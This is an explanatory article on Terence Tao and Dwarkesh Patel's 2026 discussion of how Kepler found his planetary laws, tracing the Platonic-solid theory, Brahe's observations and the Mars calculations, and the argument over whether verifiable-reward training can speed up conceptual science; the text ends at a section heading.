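# Terence Tao on how Kepler found the planetary laws, and how long science takes to verify an idea

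## What Tao and Patel said in the interview

Johannes Kepler (1571–1630) was a German astronomer who worked out three laws describing how the planets move around the Sun. He published the first two in 1609 and the third in 1619, and Isaac Newton later explained all three with one theory of gravity. Historians and philosophers have long used the episode to think about scientific method, including how much Kepler relied on data and how much on guesswork, and how anyone at the time could have known he was right. In 2026 the episode came up in a debate about whether artificial intelligence will speed up science most where researchers can check an idea quickly.

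The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the mathematician Terence Tao to retell how Kepler found the planetary laws, as a way into discussing AI and mathematics. The conversation appeared in *Terence Tao*, an episode of Patel's interview programme released on 20 March 2026. Two days later, the blog New Savanna reprinted the Kepler passage in *Terrence Tao talks with Dwarkesh Patel about Kepler discovering his 3 laws* (2026).

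Tao holds the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and has worked at the University of California, Los Angeles, since 1996, as Bumiller (2026) reports in *Why One of the World's Greatest Mathematicians Is on a 'War Footing'*. He describes his interest in astronomy as amateur, though he has made a series of videos on how astronomers measured cosmic distances. Earlier that month, on 4 March, he had discussed AI's effect on mathematical research with Mark Chen of OpenAI, and a paper followed, Klowden and Tao's *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026). Patel is a commentator on AI rather than a researcher. Triggerpod, another podcast, introduced him as co-author of *The Scaling Era*, an oral history of AI, and as one of *Time*'s hundred most influential people in the field. Neither man is a historian of science, and both told the history to make a point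 about something else.

### Tao's retelling and the three laws

Tao began with Nicolaus Copernicus, who proposed a heliocentric system, with the Sun at the centre, as a rival to Ptolemy's ancient geocentric system, with the Earth at the centre. Copernicus kept the orbits circular. Kepler noticed that their sizes seemed to follow a geometric pattern. The six known planets left five gaps, there are exactly five Platonic solids (perfectly regular solids, such as the cube), and nesting the solids between the planets' spheres gave nearly the right spacing. To confirm this he needed the observations of Tycho Brahe, a wealthy Dane who had spent decades recording planetary positions with the naked eye. Brahe handed the data over in small pieces, and Tao said that Kepler eventually "just stole the data". The beautiful theory turned out to be wrong by about 10 per cent. After years of trying to repair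 it, Kepler worked out that the actual orbits were ellipses and found the rule for how a planet's speed changes. These were his first two laws, and the third came about ten years later. Kepler had no explanation for any of them. Tao was talking off the cuff and got some details wrong (he put a cube between the Earth and Mars, where Kepler had a dodecahedron), but the outline is sound.

He also stated the laws loosely, as people do aloud. In full they are:

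1. **The ellipse law.** Each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. An ellipse is a closed curve around two points, the foci, such that the distances from any point on the curve to the two foci always add up to the same total. As a formula, r = a(1 − e²)/(1 + e cos θ). Here r is the planet's distance from the Sun, a is half the ellipse's long axis, and θ is the angle the planet has travelled since its closest approach to the Sun. The eccentricity e measures how far the ellipse departs from a circle, for which e = 0.
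2. **The area law.** The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves faster when it is nearer the Sun. As a formula, ½r²(dθ/dt) = πab/T, where b is half the short axis and T is the time the planet takes to go round once. The right-hand side is the area of the whole ellipse divided by the period, and it does not change along the orbit.
3. **The period law.** The square of the period is proportional to the cube of a. With T in years and a in astronomical units (one unit is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun), this becomes T² = a³. Jupiter's a is 5.20, whose cube is 140.6, and the square root of that is 11.86, which is Jupiter's period in years.

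Patel explained why Kepler's third law mattered so much to Newton, and a short derivation supports him. A planet that orbits in a circle of radius r with period T moves at speed 2πr/T. A body moving in a circle at speed v accelerates towards the centre at v²/r, so the planet's acceleration is 4π²r/T². Kepler could not explain his third law, T² = kr³ for some constant k, but substituting it gives an acceleration of 4π²/(kr²). Since Newton held that force is mass times acceleration, the Sun's pull must weaken with the square of the distance, as in his law of gravity.

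### "Kepler was a high-temperature LLM"

Patel offered Tao a "take" that compared Kepler to a large language model (LLM) running at high temperature. An LLM is an AI system trained to predict text, which can also propose hypotheses, proofs and programs. Its temperature setting controls how often it picks a less likely continuation, so a high temperature makes the output more varied and stranger. Patel suggested that Kepler spent his career trying one odd relationship after another. Kepler's third law appears in a book about the musical harmonies of the planets, in which the Earth's notes are mi-fa-mi and stand for misery and famine. Patel argued that LLMs could try such ideas for twenty years, provided they had data like Brahe's observations to check each one against. In his view, one of the many ideas works, and the regularity it reveals can drive deep progress later.

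Tao accepted part of this. Kepler did cycle through many ideas, he said, and probably never published most of the failures. But he moved the credit. People celebrate the moment of inspiration, which is one of perhaps a dozen steps in solving a scientific problem, and without "an equal amount of verification" the output is slop. So Brahe deserves celebrating too, for data that Tao put at ten times more precise than anything before. (Astronomers of the period reckoned such precision in arcminutes. An arcminute is one sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about 30 arcminutes wide.)

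Tao and Patel then disagreed mildly about what kind of scientist Kepler was. Tao said that much modern work starts from a huge dataset and extracts patterns from it, whereas Kepler already had theories when he came to Brahe's data. Patel thought the modern description fitted Kepler rather well, because his early theories were wrong and he found the laws only after he had the data and could keep trying ideas against it. Tao conceded that the third law was "a little bit like this", since Kepler fitted a curve to the data, but he thought Kepler had been lucky because he had only six planets to fit it to.

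### The loop, and who said how long it is

A verification loop is the cycle of proposing an idea, testing it and learning whether it was right. In a tight loop, the answer comes quickly and reliably. Verification loops matter in AI because of reinforcement learning (RL), in which developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well. RL takes many attempts, so it works best with a verifiable reward, which is a score that a program can compute reliably, such as whether software passes its tests. Many scientific ideas have no such score. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a new diet of bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose the diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

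The best-known sentence connected with the interview comes from Patel's introduction to the episode, where he wrote that the verification loop for correct ideas can be "decades (or even millennia) long". He was answering people who expect AI to make especially fast progress in science because of tight verification loops. In the same few lines, he wrote that better theories can make worse predictions for a time, and that they survive through a mixture of judgment and rules of thumb that nobody can yet articulate, let alone build into an RL loop. Tao said neither thing in those terms, though it is easy to credit the best-known sentence to him because the episode carries his name.

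Patel partly shares the view he was answering. During the conversation he asked why Darwin's theory of evolution came almost two centuries after Newton's *Principia*, though it seems the easier idea. He suggested that Newton could calculate the Moon's orbit and check the result, while Darwin's evidence was cumulative and retrospective. He wondered whether fields with a "tight data loop" would eventually progress much faster, even where their ideas are harder. That is close to the optimists' premise, but he doubts that the big conceptual steps in science come with such a loop.

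Tao answered the Darwin question by talking about persuasion. Darwin wrote in plain English and made a compelling case despite large gaps, such as having no mechanism of heredity. Newton wrote in Latin and kept some of his best insights from rivals, and his work spread only after others had explained it more simply. Tao did not see how anyone could score skill at persuasion precisely enough to train on it, and thought it might stay "forever the human side of science".

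Tao made his main claims about AI in reply to a different question, about whether millions of AIs hunting for regularities would bring progress like Kepler's. He said that AI has made generating ideas almost effortless, much as the internet did for communication, and that the bottleneck is now checking them. Scientists can argue over a single paper and reach a consensus in a few years, but he said this breaks down when a thousand papers arrive every day, and journals were already reporting floods of AI-generated submissions. Scientists would have to sort the sound ideas from the unsound, then pick out the ones that move a subject forward.

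For that last task, Tao offered no method beyond what he called "the test of time". Deep learning, the approach behind today's AI, was a niche field for years before it produced results. An idea's success can also depend on what everyone else adopts. Tao pointed out that the number ten isn't special, but counting in tens is useful because the whole world has standardised on it. No one could grade an idea objectively by looking at it in isolation, without its past and its future. He concluded that models "may never" be able to learn to grade ideas by reinforcement, as they learn to solve "much more localized problems".

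Tao also agreed with Patel about theories that start badly, saying, "Often, the ultimately correct theory initially is worse in many ways." His example was Copernicus. Geocentric astronomers had had more than a thousand years to refine Ptolemy's system, which relied on epicycles, small circles whose centres move along larger ones. Tao said that Copernicus offered something much simpler but much less accurate, and that only Kepler's version beat Ptolemy's. Patel has since denied that Copernicus's system was simpler. Tao added that progress often means deleting an assumption. For example, people who thought that objects naturally come to rest could not see how the Earth could move without everyone falling over.

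Patel returned to the theme with Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Michael Nielsen* (2026), released on 7 April. He then wrote the argument out in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* (2026), released on 30 June, features the maker of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown and uses a century-long loop in algebra as its example.

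The AI that Tao and Patel had in mind in March is already out of date. In March, Tao put an AI tool's chance of solving any given Erdős problem (one of the many questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős) at 1 or 2 per cent, and expected teams of humans and AI to dominate mathematics for a lot longer. By October, OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and released more than 350 other findings. Tao was by then telling Bumiller that he was "on a war footing". In Tao (2026), *Math 2.0*, the notice of a public lecture in October, he complained that the field now puts too much emphasis on having AI solve open problems. Patel's view changed more than Tao's. In Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, in large part because of its progress in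 verifiable domains.

### The argument in steps

The argument below combines what Tao and Patel said. Neither laid it out in order, and they did not share every part of it.

1. AI improves fastest at tasks where a program can check the answer quickly and reliably, because reinforcement learning can use the check as a reward. (Patel; Tao said something similar about Lean, a proof checker, which is software that confirms each step of a formally written proof.)
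2. Kepler found his laws by trying many relationships, most of them wrong, against a trustworthy body of data, and language models can do the same. (Patel.)
3. Proposing ideas now costs almost nothing, so the bottleneck in science is checking and evaluating them. (Tao.)
4. A correct theory can at first predict worse than an incorrect rival, as Copernicus's did beside Ptolemy's. (Both.)
5. Decisive evidence for a correct theory can take decades or even millennia to arrive. (Patel.)
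6. Which ideas matter shows only in their later use, and scientists who judge sooner rely on a sense that nobody knows how to turn into a reward. (Both, with different emphasis.)

**Conclusion.** Training on verifiable rewards will speed up the parts of science where ideas can be checked quickly, but it will not by itself teach AI to make or recognise large conceptual advances.

The first two premises favor AI, and someone who accepts both could expect it to find many useful regularities. The last three raise different kinds of doubt. Under premise 5, checking is slow, though better instruments might speed it up. Premise 4 is a more serious problem. A model rewarded in 1543 for predicting where the planets would appear would have learned to prefer Ptolemy's wrong theory, and faster testing would only have led it to that mistake sooner.

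The argument depends most on premise 6. Astronomers accepted the Earth's motion before the final proof, as Patel himself stresses, so something else persuaded them. If it was a skill that a model can learn without a specific reward for it, from reading what scientists wrote or as a by-product of training on other problems, then the conclusion holds for one training method, and we can infer little from it about AI in general. Patel allowed for this possibility. He suggested to Nielsen on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if good scientific taste is much the same in different fields, developers could give AIs that taste, and it "would maybe be enough". He told Sanderson on the podcast in June that ways to train for conceptual work would probably turn up fairly soon, though they would have to differ from the current one.

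Tao said that there is only one history of science, with perhaps a hundred stories of turning points, and he did not think that was enough data to measure what progress is or which strategies bring it about. This difficulty applies to the whole discussion, including his own part in it. He would have liked the records of a million alien civilisations, each of which made its discoveries in a different order.

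## The Platonic solids and Tycho Brahe's observations

Kepler had a complete theory of the planets' spacing before he had any good data. He was a young mathematics teacher in Graz, in southern Austria. He had intended to become a clergyman, and had become enthusiastic about Copernicus at university in Tübingen. By his own account (abridged in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler*, 2008), he wanted to know why there were six planets, why their orbits were the sizes they were, and why they moved as they did. He spent most of the summer of 1595 on attempts that failed.

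On 19 July, Kepler was drawing a diagram for his class showing where Jupiter overtakes Saturn in the sky. This happens about every twenty years, each time eight signs of the zodiac further on. Lines joining the successive meeting points form a series of near-triangles inside a circle, and they outline a smaller circle in the middle. Kepler thought the two circles had almost the same proportion as the orbits of Saturn and Jupiter. The match was loose, since an equilateral triangle gives a ratio of 2 and Copernicus's figures for the two planets give about 1.75. He tried other flat figures for the gaps between the other planets, but none worked. Regular polygons also couldn't explain why there were only six planets, because there are infinitely many of them. Then he asked himself why flat figures should fit between solid orbits, and turned to the Platonic solids.

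Only five Platonic solids are possible. At least three faces have to meet at each corner of a solid, and their angles there must add up to less than 360 degrees, or the corner would lie flat. Equilateral triangles have angles of 60 degrees, so they can meet in threes, fours or fives, which makes the tetrahedron, the octahedron and the icosahedron. Squares can meet only in threes (the cube), and so can pentagons (the dodecahedron). Three hexagons make 360 degrees, so they can't form a corner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johannes Kepler* stresses how much this limit mattered to Kepler, because Euclid had proved it and so the number of gaps between planets, and therefore of planets, seemed to follow by necessity.

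### How the solids fix the distances

Every Platonic solid has an outer sphere that passes through all its corners and an inner sphere that touches the centre of every face. The ratio of the outer radius to the inner radius is the same however large the solid is. In a cube with sides of length 2, the face centres lie at distance 1 from the middle and the corners at √(1² + 1² + 1²) = √3, so the ratio is √3, or about 1.73. The octahedron has the same ratio. For the tetrahedron it is exactly 3, and for the dodecahedron and icosahedron it is about 1.26. In his book of 1619, translated as *Harmonies of the World* (1939), Kepler set the outer radius at 100,000 and gave the inner one as 57,735 for the cube, 33,333 for the tetrahedron and 79,465 for the dodecahedron.

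Kepler started from the Earth's sphere and worked in both directions. He put a dodecahedron around it, with corners that reached the sphere of Mars. He then put a tetrahedron around Mars's sphere, reaching to Jupiter's, and a cube around Jupiter's, reaching to Saturn's. He put an icosahedron inside the Earth's sphere to hold the sphere of Venus, and an octahedron inside Venus's sphere to hold Mercury's.

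A planet's distance from the Sun varies, however, because even in Copernicus's system the circles were off-centre. Kepler therefore gave each sphere a thickness, making it a shell whose inner surface lay at the planet's least distance from the Sun and whose outer surface lay at its greatest. The corners of each solid touched the inner surface of the shell outside it, and the centres of its faces touched the outer surface of the shell inside it. Kepler took the thickness of the shells from astronomical tables, so the solids had to account only for the gaps between them. He also insisted on measuring from the Sun itself, as the Diagonal Argument blog post *From Kepler to Ptolemy 17* (2025) points out. Copernicus had measured from the empty point at the centre of the Earth's orbit.

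The table below compares each solid with the real proportions. The column of mean distances ignores the thickness of the shells. The last two columns account for it by dividing the outer planet's least distance by the inner planet's greatest. Kepler had Copernicus's figures in 1596, and the modern ones show how he would have fared with perfect data.

| Gap | Solid | Solid's ratio | Mean distances, modern | Shells, Copernicus | Shells, modern |
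|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn–Jupiter | Cube | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.57 | 1.66 |
| Jupiter–Mars | Tetrahedron | 3.00 | 3.41 | 3.00 | 2.97 |
| Mars–Earth | Dodecahedron | 1.26 | 1.52 | 1.32 | 1.36 |
| Earth–Venus | Icosahedron | 1.26 | 1.38 | 1.26 | 1.35 |
| Venus–Mercury | Octahedron | 1.73 | 1.87 | 1.38 | 1.54 |

With Copernicus's figures, the tetrahedron and the icosahedron fit almost perfectly, and the dodecahedron misses by about 5 per cent. The cube's ratio is 10 per cent too large, which Kepler excused by saying that nobody would be surprised, given how far away Jupiter and Saturn are. The octahedron's ratio is 25 per cent too large. Kepler changed the rule for Mercury alone, letting its sphere fill the square formed by four of the octahedron's edges instead of stopping at the faces, which brings the ratio down to 1.41.

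The order of the solids also gave him some freedom. Five solids can fill five gaps in 120 ways, but because two pairs of solids share a ratio, these give only 30 different spacings. Kepler gave reasons for his order, though they are hard to take seriously now. In the ninth chapter of the *Mysterium Cosmographicum* (1596), where he published the theory, he matched the cube's right angles to the rigid character that astrologers gave to Saturn.

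Tao's retelling agrees fairly well with these numbers. His slip over the cube is fairly minor. By mean distances alone, a cube between the Earth and Mars would fit slightly better than Kepler's dodecahedron, since the true ratio of 1.52 is a little nearer to 1.73 than to 1.26. The dodecahedron fits better only when the shells have thickness. Tao's statement that the theory was off by "10% or something" is accurate enough for a remark made from memory. The solids miss the modern mean distances by 6 to 17 per cent, with an average of 10. With thick shells, which is the fairer test, the misses run from 1 to 13 per cent and average about 6.

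Kepler could see misfits of this size in 1596, but he could not tell whether the solids or the distances caused them. The mean distances he took from Copernicus put Saturn about 1.75 times as far from the Sun as Jupiter, while the true ratio is 1.84. An error of that size, about 5 per cent, can hide a large error in a theory. Kepler sent his book to several scholars, including Brahe, who had the means to test the theory. Brahe replied with a detailed critique in which he called the nest of solids a clever and polished speculation.

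### Brahe's island and the precision of his data

Brahe became interested in better observations in August 1563, when he was sixteen. He watched Jupiter pass Saturn and found that the standard tables had the wrong date. According to MacTutor's *Tycho Brahe*, the tables based on Ptolemy were off by nearly a month, and those based on Copernicus by days. He later persuaded the Danish crown to pay for an observatory, Uraniborg, on an island in the sound between Denmark and Sweden. There he built what the University of Rochester's *The Observations of Tycho Brahe* calls the most precise instruments before the telescope.

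These instruments were essentially very large protractors with sights. One of the best known was the mural quadrant, a quarter-circle with a radius of about two metres, fixed to a wall that ran north to south. An observer waited for a star or the Sun to cross the line of the wall, then read its height off the scale. The quadrant's size let observers measure small angles. One arcminute on its arc takes up a little over half a millimetre, which a careful person can read, but on a handheld instrument it would be too small to read.

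Historians can check how well this worked, because modern astronomers can calculate where the Sun and stars were at any time in the 1580s. Schou (2025), in *Tycho Brahe's Quadrans Muralis*, checked 1,169 heights of the Sun and 1,324 heights of stars measured with this one quadrant. Schou found random, bell-shaped scatter and a systematic error that grew in proportion to the object's height. Averaging many readings reduces scatter but not systematic error, so Brahe could not have removed all his error by observing more often.

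Whether Brahe's observations were ten times more precise than any before them, as Tao said, depends on whose estimate one uses. Kepler reported, in a passage that appears in ESA's *Tycho Brahe*, that Ptolemy by his own account did not get below 10 arcminutes in his observations. According to *Tycho Brahe, Johannes Kepler and the concept of error* (2005), Kepler put the error of Brahe's observations at 4 arcminutes or less, which would make them at least two and a half times more precise than Ptolemy's. A common modern estimate for Brahe's best measurements is about one arcminute, so Tao's factor of ten is reasonable for those measurements against Ptolemy's own estimate, but too generous for every observation Brahe recorded.

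The factor also leaves out how often Brahe observed, which may have mattered as much. Copernicus thought a few observed positions of each planet were enough. According to Dreyer's *History of the Planetary Systems from Thales to Kepler* (1906), he worked out the orbits of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn from three observations of each by Ptolemy and three of his own. He quoted only one of his own observations of Venus and none of Mercury, which he blamed on the mists of the Vistula. He told his pupil Rheticus that he would be as delighted as Pythagoras was with his theorem if his theory agreed with the observed positions to within 10 arcminutes, but Dreyer adds that he fell far short. Brahe followed the planets for decades, so someone with a new idea about an orbit could look up where the planet had been at many points along it instead of waiting years for it to come round again.

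Tao called the "extra decimal point of accuracy" essential to Kepler's results. It was essential for the ellipse, which Kepler reached by refusing to ignore an 8-arcminute disagreement between his earlier model and the observed position of Mars. Ruling out the Platonic solid model took less precision, because its distances were wrong by several per cent and any reliable set of distances would have shown the error.

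### How Kepler got the observations

Kepler reached Brahe's castle at Benatky, outside Prague, in February 1600. Brahe had left Denmark and was working for the emperor Rudolf II. He welcomed Kepler as a colleague but then treated him as a beginner. Kepler complained that he got figures mainly at meals, when Brahe would mention a detail of one planet's orbit one day and another's the next. By April they had quarrelled badly and reconciled. Brahe assigned Kepler to work on Mars, and Kepler saw that Brahe had a wealth of observations but no one to build a theory from them.

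Kepler and Brahe worked together for less than ten months in all. Kepler went home to Graz, where the Catholic authorities banished him that summer for refusing to change his faith, and he returned to Prague in October with his family. Brahe took him back gladly, since Brahe's chief assistant had just resigned, but kept guarding the data. He also made Kepler spend time on a pamphlet against a rival, Nicolaus Ursus, whom Brahe accused of plagiarism. Brahe died on 24 October 1601 after a sudden illness. On his deathbed he urged Kepler to finish the *Rudolphine Tables*, a new set of planetary tables named after the emperor. He hoped that Kepler would base them on Brahe's own system, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. Within two days of Brahe's death, the emperor gave Kepler his post as imperial mathematician.

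The post did not come with the observations. In a 1605 letter to Christopher Heydon, an English defender of astrology, Kepler admitted that when Brahe died, he quickly took the observations into his care, or perhaps usurped them, while the heirs were away or not paying attention. Tao's remark that Kepler "just stole the data" is a blunter version of this confession. In Kepler's defense, the dying Brahe had asked him to complete the tables, which he could not do without the observations.

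Brahe's heirs also had a grievance. Rudolf had offered them 20,000 talers for the observations but, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, paid only a few thousand. While the rest was unpaid, the data were the family's main leverage over him. Franz Tengnagel, a nobleman who had married Brahe's daughter, promised to publish his own work based on the observations. He was not qualified to write it and never did, but he threatened to suppress Kepler's book on Mars. They eventually compromised, and Tengnagel wrote a preface warning readers not to let Kepler's departures from Brahe confuse them. By 1605 Kepler had found the ellipse and had the evidence for his first two laws, but printing did not begin until 1608, and the book came out in the summer of 1609. This dispute delayed it more than the emperor's shortage of money did.

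### What the data did to the solids

Kepler never gave up his theory of the Platonic solids, though in Tao's version he moves on once the observations refute it. Ten years after he published the ellipse, in *Harmonies of the World*, he tested the solids one at a time against distances he had worked out from Brahe's observations. The tetrahedron still fitted. The cube's corners lay on Saturn's innermost circle, but its faces reached in to Jupiter's middle distance instead of stopping at its greatest distance. The octahedron cut deep into Mercury's shell. The dodecahedron and icosahedron left empty space on either side of the Earth, which Kepler tried to fill with the Moon's orbit, but the orbit was too small. He admitted that the fit was "not wholly equal, as I once dared to promise".

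These results agree with the modern column of the table, so by 1619 Kepler knew how badly the theory failed about as well as anyone does today. He responded by adding a sixth figure, a twelve-pointed star built on a dodecahedron. He found that when its points lay on Mars's innermost circle, its base touched the middle circle of Venus. The fit is a coincidence, although it is within 1 per cent of the modern values and closer than for most of the original five solids.

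He also argued, more convincingly, that five solids could not fix all the ratios between neighbouring planets' distances. Each planet has a greatest and a least distance from the Sun, so the distances of two neighbours can be compared in four ways, which gives twenty ratios across the five gaps. Kepler concluded that God had also used musical harmony to set how far each orbit was off-centre, and that the orbits departed slightly from the solids to allow for it. The reasoning about numbers is sound, but it also protected his theory of the solids from the data, since he could now attribute any mismatch between a solid and a gap to harmony.

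Two years later he published a second edition of the *Mysterium*, with notes on what he had since learned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he recalled in one note his early belief that the solids alone could explain the off-centre orbits. Brahe's observations had forced him to drop that claim, but he kept the rest of the model. ThatsMaths' *Kepler’s Magnificent Mysterium Cosmographicum* (2016) takes the new edition as a sign that he never abandoned it.

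The physicist Steven Weinberg, whom Diagonal Argument quotes, defends Kepler's interest in the solids. He argues that physicists still look for meaning in short lists of mathematically possible objects, and that Kepler's mistake was to look for it in the sizes of planetary orbits, which are accidents of history. Kepler had no way to know that. He did not believe that the stars were suns with planets of their own, and if the solar system is more or less the whole universe, its layout may well seem as fundamental as anything in nature. Weinberg's defence justifies the general idea better than it justifies the special rule for Mercury. It also suggests why better measurements of the six planets could not settle the matter for Kepler. They could show that the solids fitted badly, but not that the distances had no deep explanation. William Herschel's discovery of Uranus in 1781 refuted Kepler's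 proof that there had to be exactly six planets.

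## How Kepler found the ellipse and the area law

Tao told Patel that Kepler worked out the planets' actual orbits by an "incredibly clever, genius amount of data analysis", but he did not describe the analysis. He had said more in a 3Blue1Brown video on cosmic distances, the first part of which Sanderson (2025) released on 8 February 2025. According to the condensed transcript *Terence Tao on the cosmic distance ladder* (2026), Tao recalled in the video that Einstein had called Kepler's central trick an idea of pure genius.

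Kepler needed a trick because Brahe's entries for Mars gave the date and the planet's position among the stars, but not its distance. Brahe had also made every sighting from a moving Earth, and nobody knew the exact shape of Earth's orbit either.

Kepler published his solution in the *Astronomia Nova* (1609), or *New Astronomy*, which describes his false starts as well as his successes. Voelkel's *The Composition of Kepler's Astronomia nova* (2001) calls this account a "rhetorical pseudohistory". Kepler rearranged his research to win over sceptical astronomers, and never claimed that the book was a true history of it. The book's order is still the easiest to follow, but the real dates sometimes change our understanding of how he reached his results.

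### A circle that missed by 8 arcminutes

Kepler began with devices from Ptolemy's astronomy. He put Mars on a circle whose centre lay some way from the Sun. The equant, a point from which the planet would seem to turn at a constant rate, lay on the far side of the centre. Ptolemy's rule would have placed the centre exactly halfway between the Sun and the equant. Kepler instead tried to work out its position from the observations.

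Kepler measured everything from the Sun itself, as he had with the solids. Brahe objected that his own theory used the centre of the Earth's orbit and worked well. Kepler replied that Brahe's good results came from oppositions, when the Earth passes between the Sun and Mars. The three bodies are then nearly in line, so a mistake about Mars's distance hardly changes where it appears. He calculated that at other times the choice of reference point could shift Mars's predicted position by more than a degree, or two widths of the Moon. Measuring from the Sun also simplified Mars's movements north and south. Ptolemy and Copernicus had needed complicated models for these, but Kepler found that a flat orbit with a constant tilt of 1 degree 50 arcminutes was enough.

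Oppositions were still the best place to start, because only at opposition does Mars lie in the same direction from the Earth as from the Sun. Kepler had twelve oppositions to work with. His model had four unknowns: the direction of Mars's aphelion (its farthest point from the Sun), the date when Mars was there, and the distances of the Sun and the equant from the centre. Four oppositions were enough in principle to find them, but he had no formula for doing so. He guessed the direction and the date, worked out where Mars would have been at the four oppositions, and checked whether those places lay on one circle. If they didn't, he adjusted the direction and tried again. Once they did, he checked whether the circle's centre fell on the line from the Sun to the equant, and if it didn't, he adjusted the date and started over. He asked readers who found this tedious to pity him, since he had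 done it at least seventy times.

The model matched the other eight oppositions very well. According to *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), a set of lecture notes from Tufts University, its average error was about 50 arcseconds (an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute) and its largest was a little over 2 arcminutes.

The model put the centre of Mars's orbit in the wrong place. The seventy trials had placed it a little more than 0.6 of the way from the Sun to the equant, but two checks put it near the halfway point. The first used Mars's latitude, which depends partly on its distance from us, since Mars appears farther north or south of the Earth's orbital plane when it is closer. The second used sightings well away from opposition, when we see the orbit from the side. When Kepler moved the centre to near the halfway point, however, the directions the model predicted for Mars were off by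 up to 8 arcminutes.

No position for the centre could have satisfied both tests. *From Kepler to Ptolemy 27*, a later post on the Diagonal Argument blog, and the post before it explain this with modern algebra. Let M be the angle that Mars would have covered since perihelion, its closest point to the Sun, if it moved at a constant rate. Let θ be the angle it has really covered, as seen from the Sun. For the true orbit, with angles in radians and e for the eccentricity,

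θ ≈ M + 2e sin M + (5/4)e² sin 2M.

For a circle of radius 1, with the Sun at distance p from the centre and the equant at distance q,

θ ≈ M + (p + q) sin M + ½p(p + q) sin 2M.

The formulas agree if p + q = 2e and p = (5/4)e, which puts the centre 0.625 of the way from the Sun to the equant. Kepler had reached 0.61 by trial and error. But Mars's greatest and least distances come out right only if p = e, which puts the centre halfway. The last term is then too small by (1/4)e² sin 2M. Mars's eccentricity is about 0.093, so the error reaches 0.0022 radians, or 7.4 arcminutes, near the octants, about 45 degrees from the long axis of the orbit.

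Kepler wrote that because God had provided an observer as careful as Brahe, he could not ignore a discrepancy of 8 arcminutes. He wrote that those 8 arcminutes had "led to a total reformation of astronomy", as translated in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography. If he had trusted the observations only to within Ptolemy's 10 arcminutes, he would have had no reason to go on.

Kepler kept his first model even though its distances were wrong, because it gave Mars's direction from the Sun on any date about as accurately as Brahe could measure it. He called it his vicarious (stand-in) hypothesis and used it to look up directions for the rest of the work.

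### Mapping the Earth's orbit from Mars

Astronomers before Kepler gave every planet except the Earth an equant or something equivalent. They assumed that the Earth (or the Sun, for those who thought the Sun moved) went round the centre of its circle at a constant speed. This bothered Kepler, because he believed that the Sun drives the planets, so the Earth ought to slow down when it is farther away, as the others do. To test this he needed to know how the Earth's distance from the Sun changes, and he used Mars as a landmark.

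Mars returns to the same place in its orbit every 687 days. In that time the Earth moves 360 × 687/365.25 = 677 degrees around the Sun, about 43 degrees short of two full circuits. Sightings 687 days apart therefore show Mars at one fixed place from several places on the Earth's orbit. A surveyor who can see two fixed landmarks can find their own position from the angles, and Kepler found the Earth's position in the same way, with the Sun and Mars as his landmarks.

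The Sun, the Earth and Mars form a triangle on each date. The Sun's position in the sky shows in which direction the Earth lies from the Sun, and a theory of Mars, such as the vicarious hypothesis, gives the direction of Mars from the Sun. The difference is the triangle's angle at the Sun. Brahe's observation supplies the angle at the Earth, and the angle at Mars is whatever remains of 180 degrees. By the sine rule,

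(Sun–Earth distance)/(Sun–Mars distance) = sin(angle at Mars)/sin(angle at the Earth).

The Sun–Mars distance is the same each time, so it can serve as the unit of distance. The example below uses three sightings from a series of five, with angles calculated from modern values for the two orbits.

| Sighting | Days since the first | Angle at the Sun | Angle at the Earth | Angle at Mars | Sun–Earth distance |
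|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 105.00° | 47.87° | 27.13° | 0.6149 |
| Third | 1,374 | 21.10° | 132.28° | 26.62° | 0.6056 |
| Fifth | 2,748 | 66.35° (other side) | 78.07° | 35.58° | 0.5947 |

The Earth's first and fifth positions are almost opposite each other, near its aphelion and perihelion. Half the difference between their distances from the Sun is 0.0101, and the average of the two distances is 0.6048. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.0167, so the centre of the orbit lies about 1.7 per cent of its radius from the Sun. In Brahe's theory the figure was 3.6 per cent, which would make the distances vary about twice as much.

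Kepler's own results were much less tidy. An error of 2 arcminutes in the first sighting's angle at the Earth changes the distance by about 0.17 per cent, a tenth of the effect he was looking for, and he had other sources of error as well. Working with three sightings at a time, he got values from 0.0153 to 0.025. He also took the Sun's smallest and largest apparent widths to be in the ratio 30 to 31, which gave 0.0164. He settled on exactly half of Brahe's 0.03584, or about 0.018, rather than an average of his results, because his physics and Ptolemy's rule for the other planets led him to expect half. Brahe had attributed the whole change in the Sun's apparent speed to perspective, but Kepler attributed only half of it to perspective and the rest to the Earth really speeding up and slowing down.

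Tao's version in *Terence Tao on the cosmic distance ladder* uses the same trick but makes the problem harder than the one Kepler faced. In the video, each set of five sightings gives five positions of the Earth relative to an unknown position of Mars. Kepler then has to fit many such sets together, using the fact that Mars moves only slightly from one day to the next. Kepler actually already had good directions for Mars, first from Brahe's older theory and then from his own vicarious hypothesis.

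Kepler treated the Earth's orbit as an off-centre circle at this point, and still did so when he tested his final theory of Mars. The transcript is wrong to say that he also saw at this point that the orbit was an ellipse. The Earth's orbit is only about 0.014 per cent narrower than it is long, far too little for anyone to measure this way.

Kepler also discovered earlier than his book suggests that the Earth needed an equant. Voelkel dates this to Kepler's first months with Brahe in 1600, before Kepler had finished the vicarious hypothesis. Brahe objected strongly to mixing physics with astronomy, and after Brahe's death his former chief assistant, Christian Longomontanus, urged Kepler to stop doing it. Kepler therefore put his unsuccessful circular orbit first in the book, so that he seemed to turn to physics only after the traditional method had failed.

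### The area law came first

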